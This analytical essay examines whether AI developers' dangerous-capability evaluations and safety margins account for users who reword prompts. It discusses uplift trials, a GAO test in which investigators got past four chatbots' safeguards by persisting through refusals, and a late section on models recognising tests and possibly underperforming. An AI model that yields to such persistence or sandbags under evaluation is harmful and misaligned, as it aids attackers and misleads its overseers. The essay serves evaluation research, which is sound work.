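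The comparison is a little unfair to the novices because the first two figures for models alone appear to come from the best model on each test. The researchers could identify that model from the answer key, whereas a novice had to guess which one to trust. The novices' clear win on Humanity's Last Exam is also doubtful because a few participants found questions from that test posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

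Refusals explain little of the gap, since about 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. More likely, the novices couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. Most of them (83%) tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that the others sometimes rejected correct answers. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

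Laboratory work also requires manual skills, which a chatbot can only describe. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

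Three of those tasks, growing cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing virus particles, formed the main sequence. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

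The trial has no score for the model alone because a chatbot can't do lab work, but it gives some evidence about how people use models when refusals seldom stop them. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, and every participant had four hours of training in using models. Even so, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, although judging the health of cells is partly a visual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

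People who used the models more weren't significantly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that good results may require more prompting skill than the participants had. That is plausible, but people who are stuck may ask more questions, which would hide any benefit of heavier use.

The DNA task is the hardest to interpret. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, and the novices using them ordered materials sooner than the other group but were no more likely to order the right ones. Either the models lacked the ability, or the novices failed to elicit it. An evaluator could test this by giving the same models the same problems in an expert's words. If the models then succeeded, that would suggest they had an ability the novices failed to elicit.

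Both trials used models from 2025. Newer models may need less skilful prompting, but neither trial can show that.

### Penetration testers with an AI agent

People can contribute more when a task has many stages and each stage gives visible results. One example is penetration testing, which means breaking into a network with the owner's permission to report its weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 40 people each attack an identical test network for eight hours. They paired participants mainly by experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to have access to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the Claude Code scaffold. They also ran the same model and scaffold once without a human, with the same time limit.

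Each confirmed weakness earned between 1 and 8 points, depending on its severity.

| Result | People without the model | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | no |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports a similar benefit in defence, where non-experts detected intrusions significantly better when they worked with a model. But in the penetration-testing trial, as in the biology tests, the model alone scored higher than the average person using it.

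The result changes when we look at how far each attacker got. Everyone broke into the outer part of the network, as did the model alone. Most of the people with the model then found weaknesses in the internal network, which the model alone never did. Participants intervened in the model's work 1,131 times, nearly half the time to tell it what to do next. They intervened most often while trying to extend an attack.

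Yu and colleagues conclude that people and models together can get further than either can alone. The evidence about people working alone is good, because only three of the 20 who worked without the model got inside. The evidence about the model alone is weak, because it had only one run, which failed. By the zero-success formula, one failure gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 95% on the model's chance of getting inside.

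The trial also tests whether users have an advantage in numbers. The 20 people with the model found an average of about 15 weaknesses each but 104 different ones between them, so each would have known about far more if they had shared their results. A developer could get some of this benefit by running the model 20 times. It is unclear how much, because people using the same model tended to follow similar routes through the network, and the model's own runs might be even more alike.

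### Getting past refusals

In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports that two of the chatbots produced information for attacks with explosives and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours to produce a plan. Every chatbot at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past the safeguards each time.

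The investigators checked the plans through their own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One expert was a fire department's bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO judged all four plans feasible.

The tests are good evidence that persistence works. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports one company's account of more than 300 of the prompts. About a third received harmless answers, a third were refused, and in the rest the model redirected the user to something less harmful. The investigators therefore kept going after about 100 refusals. Sending each request once and counting the refusals would have made the safeguards look much stronger.

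However, the tests don't show how much ability the chatbots added, because no second group of investigators tried to make the same plans without one. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. That may well be true, but the tests didn't measure how long the work takes without a chatbot. Nobody carried out the plans either, so the tests don't show whether a novice could have followed them.

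The tests can't rank the four products, because the investigators assigned each one at random to a single type of attack and tested it once. Anthropic also objected to the comparison between models. The tests mostly concern refusals and provide little evidence about missed ability.

FUSE, a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, scores some of these things separately. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, applied it to chemical and biological risks in 12 commercial models released over 41 months. The attacker they had in mind has a general scientific education but no expertise in the field and no laboratory. They measured three things:

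- Knowledge is the model's performance on multiple-choice questions, adjusted for how hard each question is.
- Defence is how well the model resists an automated questioner that adapts to its replies over several turns.
- Harm is how useful the output would be to an attacker when the model does comply. Jin and colleagues report it together with the share of requests that produce no such output.

The three scores were only weakly to moderately related. Models with similar knowledge differed a lot in defence, and strong defence didn't make a model's output less useful once it complied. Newer models knew more in every model family, while the usefulness of compliant answers stayed within a band of 8.6 points. A single figure for "dangerous capability" would hide these differences. Jin and colleagues also separate the model's refusals from requests that the company's service silently drops. These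 drops reached 78.6% for one model, but someone who obtained the model without the service would not face them.

Another language model graded the conversations and answers, and three human experts scored a sample. The experts agreed closely with one another, but the automated judge's scores were higher than theirs by 23.8 points out of 100 for defence and 18.4 for harm. A high defence score means that a model resists well, so the first error makes models look safer and the second makes them look more dangerous. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. The judge's scores would need correction before anyone compared them with a capability threshold.

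FUSE also has limited value for estimating per-query elicitation, because the questioner adapts only in the defence test. The knowledge test uses direct questions, and the harm test uses a separate set of open-ended requests. Both could miss an answer that a model knows but gives only when the question is worded differently.

### Which users can approach the per-item best

A user can approach the per-item best only if they can tell when an attempt has succeeded, which is easiest in computer attacks. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an attacker who used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and report the results. Each test shows whether the product caught the code, so the attacker can discard failures and keep trying. With enough attempts, such a user could exceed the per-item best.

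Repeated attempts need not cost much. At the roughly $10 per run that the UK AI Security Institute paid on its cyber tasks, 100 attempts would cost about $1,000. Still, budgets do limit some skilled users. In a survey by Yu and colleagues of 159 people who use models for penetration testing, 48% named limits on resources or services as a reason for not using models more. Three-quarters said they substantially verify a model's output before building on it, so they seem both able to check outputs and in the habit of doing so.

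Users who can reliably check whether an attempt worked can partly make up for a lack of skill. The same GAO report describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to break into devices with stolen passwords. The attacker needed little expertise to see which logins had worked. But the devices were poorly protected, so the case doesn't show that the attacker elicited any model's full capabilities.

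Trained biologists can reject many bad answers without running an experiment, because they can spot a wrong reagent or an impossible step. They can probably come close to the per-item best on questions they can check from their own knowledge, but not where the only test is an experiment that takes weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that Anthropic reported in September 2026 that "working scientists" had circumvented its biology safeguards, though the company did not assert that they intended harm.

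A novice working alone on biology is likely to get much less from a model. Suppose a novice follows a five-step plan and acts on a model's advice only when completely confident in it. If that advice is right 45% of the time, as it was for the most confident participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, all five steps would be right only about 2% of the time, assuming independent errors. Asking another model to check the plan may not help much if that model grades as leniently as the judge in FUSE. Motivation doesn't remove the problem either. ABC News mentions an AI company's report that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model.

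An organised group with enough money can have most of an evaluator's advantages. It can hire experts, equip a laboratory and pay for as many runs as it needs. If the model's weights are public, the group can also remove the refusal training and fine-tune the model on its own task. It would lack an answer key, but it could test the outputs directly. An evaluator's best result on each item may be a fair estimate of what such a group could elicit, or even too low if better scaffolds appear after the test.

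The trials mostly report averages, and an average novice's failure is less reassuring when many people are trying. If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Their chances probably aren't fully independent, because people using the same model will often get the same wrong answers. But once one person finds a prompt that works, the others can copy it.

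## Whether reported safety margins allow for adaptive users

Suppose a model solves 40 of the 100 items in a dangerous capability test, and the developer has set its threshold at 50%. The usual 95% confidence interval is:

$$0.40 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{100}} = 0.40 \pm 0.096$$

The interval ends at 49.6%, so the model appears to pass. The evaluator then reruns all 100 items in a second wording. For simplicity, the model always gives the same result on the same prompt.

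| | Solved in wording 2 | Failed in wording 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in wording 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Failed in wording 1 | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The model solves 15 of the 60 items it had failed, so it can solve 55 of the 100 in at least one wording, which puts per-item success above the threshold. A developer who had happened to start with wording 2 would have reported 45%, with an interval reaching 54.8%, and the model would not have passed.

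### Why a wider interval does not close the gap

Widening the interval would not reliably account for users who reword their prompts. Messing's correction for MMLU would stretch it to between about 18% and 62%, which includes 55% only by luck. With 2,500 items in the same proportions, the ordinary interval would shrink to between 38.1% and 41.9% while per-item success stayed at 55%, so the evaluator would have a more precise estimate of a quantity that doesn't describe those users.

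The widened interval also extends downward, to 18%, which makes no sense for per-item success. The model has already solved 40 of these items, and trying more wordings can't undo that. Because rewording can only raise the per-item figure, a developer should add its effect as a correction before putting an error bar around the result.

A developer could instead measure the gap between wordings and subtract it from the threshold. The gap here is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 22. Subtracting 15 points lowers the threshold for wording 1 to 35%, so the model's score of 40% would trigger a response. But a 15-point margin is right only for models and tests with a similar gap. In the tests by Thakur and colleagues, rewording raised scores far more on hard mathematics problems than on school-level ones. The developer would have to measure the gap again for each model and each test,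 and a third wording might widen it.

The right comparison also depends on why the developer set the threshold at 50%. If the developer reasoned that an attacker who can get answers to half of these items has enough help to be dangerous, the threshold should be compared with the 55% figure, because an attacker who can recognise a right answer will reword the questions that fail. On that comparison, the model has crossed the threshold.

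The developer may instead have taken the 50% from an older model that experts judged to be borderline dangerous and that got that score with one wording per item. In that case, 40% is the figure to compare with 50%. If the older model solved 70% of the items in at least one of the two wordings, comparing 55% with 70% also shows that the new model is weaker. Comparing 55% with 50% would raise a false alarm by making the new model look stronger.

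### What the frameworks promise

The most important thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI are not percentages. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, the report published with those models, Anthropic sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

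OpenAI's top cybersecurity threshold is similar. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model at the "Critical" level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The company defines its threshold in words, so nobody can calculate a margin by subtracting a test score from it. Any margin the company keeps lies in the judgement of the people who decide whether the evidence fits the definition. This has some advantages, because a single percentage invites the mistakes in the example above, but outside readers can't check how large the margin is.

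Anthropic has moved further in this direction. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for an earlier model, describes a version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, that puts less weight on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The company also publishes periodic reports covering all its models, and the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, list updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. A reader comparing margins from year to year has to work out whether a difference comes from a change in the model or in the threshold.

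The EU's code of practice goes further by requiring a margin for under-elicitation, but it lets companies decide how large that margin should be. Anthropic says its separate Frontier Compliance Framework describes how it meets the code and California's frontier AI law.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI published in December 2025, is the broadest comparison of the promises themselves. SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

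The scores for risk analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds, are more relevant here. The median was 17%, and the best practices combined scored 39%, the lowest such figure of the four areas. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The researchers argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. It is hard to see how a company could size a margin without first defining the level of risk the margin is meant to prevent.

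These scores measure written commitments, so a company with a vague framework may still test carefully. Some of the texts, including Anthropic's, are also out of date. The wording of a commitment still has legal consequences, because the California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although SaferAI's researchers note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can be caught breaking a promise to keep a 15-point margin, but probably not a promise to take uncertainty into account "as appropriate".

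### What the system cards report

The system cards of autumn 2026 describe a good deal of elicitation, much of it going beyond asking each question once. The table lists what the two companies report about their test conditions. The OpenAI column draws on several of the company's recent models.

| Condition | Anthropic (Claude Mythos 5.1) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | An earlier "helpful-only" version, used for red teaming, uplift trials and the automated CB-1 tests | A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, given to an outside tester |
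| Reasoning | Extended thinking | Maximum effort in capability tests (GPT-5.6) |
| Testers who can adapt | Experts and non-experts who revise their requests | Automated attackers that respond to the model's answers, in tests of refusals (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Uncertainty | Each expert's rating shown separately | 95% intervals, in tests of refusals (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Margin | CB-1 "conservatively treated" as reached | Safeguards added once GPT-6 Astra might reach Critical |

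In the last row, both companies describe a precaution and not a number of points.

In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Maximum effort is sensible for a safety test, but "upper bound" is too strong because this maximizes only one setting. If the model misreads an ambiguous question, more reasoning may only produce a longer answer to the wrong question, and a user who rewords the question could still get a better result.

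OpenAI already reports something close to the right statistic for adaptive users when it tests refusals. Attackers get $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it gives unsafe help in none of them. The equivalent for capability is the share of tasks the model solves at least once in $n$ attempts, with the prompt revised after each failure.

OpenAI publishes results for repeated attempts on at least one cybersecurity test, SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI's figures, reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

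If all the tasks had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts at each, so it must have had very little chance on many of the 31% it never solved. Rewording those tasks might show whether Sol lacked the ability to solve them.

### Where a margin matters

An underestimate does little harm when the developer has already concluded that a model crosses the threshold. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's findings that two models released in November 2026 meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold, one level down, for biology and chemistry. Because Critical is the highest level, a better prompt couldn't raise the cybersecurity rating.

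Outside tests support that finding. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built with no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards turned off, both models solved it, and a success of this kind needs no safety margin.

Safety margins matter for findings that a model is below a capability threshold. OpenAI concluded that the smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, is below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and it placed neither model at Critical for biology. Mowshowitz doubts that either model is Critical for biology but is not confident, partly because the models may recognise tests and underperform.

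Anthropic's main negative finding is that Mythos 5.1 doesn't reach CB-2. Anthropic gives four reasons: weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. The card's evidence suggests that some of these weaknesses would give adaptive users more trouble than others.

Prompting seems to do little to improve a model's weak ideas. Both experts and generalists reported that the model kept arriving at the same design however they prompted it. This is useful evidence because they were free to reword their prompts, and it suggests little within-item variance in this particular ability.

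Poor calibration is different because a user who knows what to challenge gets a better plan from the same model. The model gave over-optimistic plans and told users that real obstacles were no problem, but it readily revised those plans when challenged. CB-2 is about well-resourced teams, who are more likely than novices to know what to challenge. Anthropic is right to count the first answer as a flaw in the product, but the revised answer should carry more weight for this threshold.

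The testers' own experience supports this. A group of Anthropic's science fellows, taking part in red teaming for the first time, tried to design a novel or enhanced agent. They reported needing their expertise to frame queries that produced useful information. Their plans still had serious gaps, and Anthropic rated them only marginally feasible.

Another exercise supplied prompting skill by pairing each of five biologists with PhDs with a specialist in language models. Each pair spent 16 hours working out how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus, a harmless counterpart to a weapons task. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are too few to show much about averages.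 The design still imitates a well-resourced attacker better than a fixed set of questions does, because the teams could revise their prompts throughout.

The closest thing to a measured margin in the card is the experts' rating scale, which runs from 0 (nothing beyond a web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two of the three chemistry experts put Mythos 5.1 at about the level of a knowledgeable specialist (3), and the third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. No expert has yet given a model a 4, the level that most resembles CB-2, so the highest ratings are one point below that level.

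The spread between 0 and 3 for the same model matters more than it would in an ordinary survey, because some experts may have got more out of the model than others. They may also have worked on different scenarios or judged by different standards. If some did get more out of the model, the highest credible rating is the relevant one for estimating misuse, and averaging the three ratings would hide it. Publishing each rating, as Anthropic does, lets readers see the highest. A larger panel would probably produce a higher maximum.

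The test results could be too low for two reasons. The red teamers generally used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic calls representative but which may have been somewhat weaker than the final one. Even with its safeguards removed, that version occasionally refused or underperformed on dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

An error in one negative finding can also carry over to the next model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later in September, bases its CB-2 finding partly on the model's lack of improvement on several weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1. Comparing two models tested in the same way is efficient, and shared errors may partly cancel, but the comparison gives little evidence of how far Opus 5.5 is from the threshold if better prompting would have removed a weakness in Mythos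 5.1.

A margin for wording would not cover models that behave differently because they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) looked at the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the model's automated behaviour audits, readings of its internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. These audits test conduct, not capability, but the same gap in a capability test would leave an error of unknown size in the score.

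### The 2025 criticism

In 2025, critics argued that the companies' evaluation reports mostly failed to support the conclusions drawn from them. OpenAI's model o3, for example, matched or clearly beat human experts on three biology tests, and a fourth test was nearly too easy for it. The company said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, but it didn't explain why those scores fell short of the threshold or which scores would have crossed it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of professional-level hacking exercises without internet access, and the company named no score that would have counted as dangerous.

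Google DeepMind faced the same objection. It said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely get users through the key bottleneck stages in making a weapon. To support this, it published results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

The critics also thought the companies were eliciting too little of their models' capability. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of a test of AI research skills and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. METR had already scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on the same tasks. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of this kind, and about 0.72 after recalculating to allow several attempts.

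The critics picked these cases because they were bad, and said there was too little public information for a systematic analysis. The cases don't establish the size of the typical error, but they show that decisions about how to run a test could change a published score by more than any plausible margin for sampling error.

The reports have since improved in some ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the tests OpenAI used to judge each threshold in a separate section from those it ran only for information, which helps answer the complaint that nobody could tell which results mattered. Anthropic's list of weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 gives readers claims they can dispute. If a future model produced good novel ideas, that would clearly count against the CB-2 finding, even without a score.

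### The developers' case

Thorough elicitation takes money and expert time, and companies release many models. Anthropic says it may skip its most laborious tests, such as trials with human participants, for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is reasonable if the earlier assessment was sound. Running the automated questions in a few more wordings takes much less money and time, and companies could do it for every release.

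Testers also work to a deadline that users don't have. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes its outside assessment in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access on 26 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model.

Developers have good reason to keep some details secret. A full account of which biology questions a model can answer, and how to ask them, would be a guide to misuse. Anthropic publishes its risk report with redactions. Keeping test material private also keeps answers out of training data. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of one exploratory test built on 21 unpublished laboratory results from seven academics. But publishing the number of wordings, attempts and tokens would not help an attacker.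 The size of the test also matters for interpreting its score. If each of the 21 results were one yes-or-no item, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 points.

The companies' stronger answer is that they act before they are certain. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, so it protects its most capable models as if they do. It judged that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 but still restricted the model's help with dual-use biology research. OpenAI likewise tightened security for Astra on preliminary evidence. In the 40-of-100 example, a developer who applied the stronger safeguards at 40% would have made the right decision despite measuring the wrong quantity.

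This approach makes measurement error less important, but it makes safety depend more on the safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the separate biological filters turned off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, and versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. Encouragingly, an outside tester found the problem before release. But the episode also shows that a layer of protection can be missing without the developer noticing. In the spring, the GAO's investigators had got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tried.

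Safeguards also differ between users of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to limit its most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first. The safety margin for approved users depends mainly on who gets approved.

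Caution can also block harmless requests, which limits how far a company can rely on it. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests that its filters block. The summary of the card gives no figure for this margin. It concerns how readily the filters step in, whereas the margin in the EU code concerns how far a test might understate the model's ability, so a company could widen one and leave the other at zero.

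For these reasons *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues that companies should always publish results from before and after they add safeguards. To illustrate a method on older models, the paper sets an arbitrary danger line at 60% accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below it with 55%. In a real decision, five points would have been a small margin for the effects of prompt wording, given how many individual answers change in the studies of other benchmarks.

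Finally, developers can point out that they rely on more than automated test scores. Red teaming and trials with human participants already include people who rewrite their prompts, so the full allowance for rewording belongs on the automated scores, and adding it to the human results as well would count rewording twice. It remains unclear whether the human testers were as skilled and patient as the attackers the company has in mind.

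### What a report would need to state

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft US government guide to good practice, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's three parts cover defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and aimed at technical staff, though NIST expects readers of evaluation reports to benefit too.

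The three parts are a convenient way to arrange the information a reader would need to check a margin. The entries below continue the invented example and do not come from the draft.

| Stage | What the report states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Whom the threshold is about | A user with a science degree, 50 attempts per question and no way to test answers in a laboratory |
| Objective | What the threshold measures | Share of items solved in at least one wording |
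| Running | Version of the model | Final version, without refusal training |
| Running | Size of the search | 100 items, 2 wordings, 1 run of each, 1 scaffold, 10 million tokens per run |
| Running | How the evaluator judged success | A grading script, with experts checking a sample |
| Reporting | Results by item | 30 solved in both wordings, 25 in one, 45 in neither |
| Reporting | Margin, and how the developer chose it | 15 points, from the gap in a pilot test |
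| Reporting | What would change the decision | Per-item success above 35% |

These entries let a reader see that the per-item success rate, which is what the developer's threshold measures, is 55% (30 plus 25 items), above both the 50% threshold and the 35% action level. They also show that the developer subtracted a 15-point allowance for rewording from a threshold that already includes it. That allowance would make sense for a score from a single wording. For a per-item score from only two wordings, the margin should instead cover the wordings, scaffolds and attempts that the evaluator didn't try.

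The user in the first row has 50 attempts per question, while the evaluator made two. The 45 unsolved items were therefore tested only lightly, and a reader could reasonably ask for more wordings of them to be tried before accepting any claim that the model can't solve them.

None of this requires the developer to reveal a question or an answer. Counts by item are as safe to publish as an average. An outside tester with access to the secret items could confirm the counts and check that the two wordings mean the same thing.

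The draft guide covers only automated benchmarks, and NIST says it expects to write further guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. Anthropic's CB-2 finding depends mostly on evidence from those other kinds, so the further guidelines would have to cover it. For a red team, the equivalent entries are the number of testers, their expertise in the subject and in prompting, the hours they spent, and both the best individual result and the typical one. Anthropic's card gives several of these for its exercise with the five biologists. With the same details for the chemistry panel, a reader could start to work out why one expert gave the model a 0 and two others found it as useful as a specialist.
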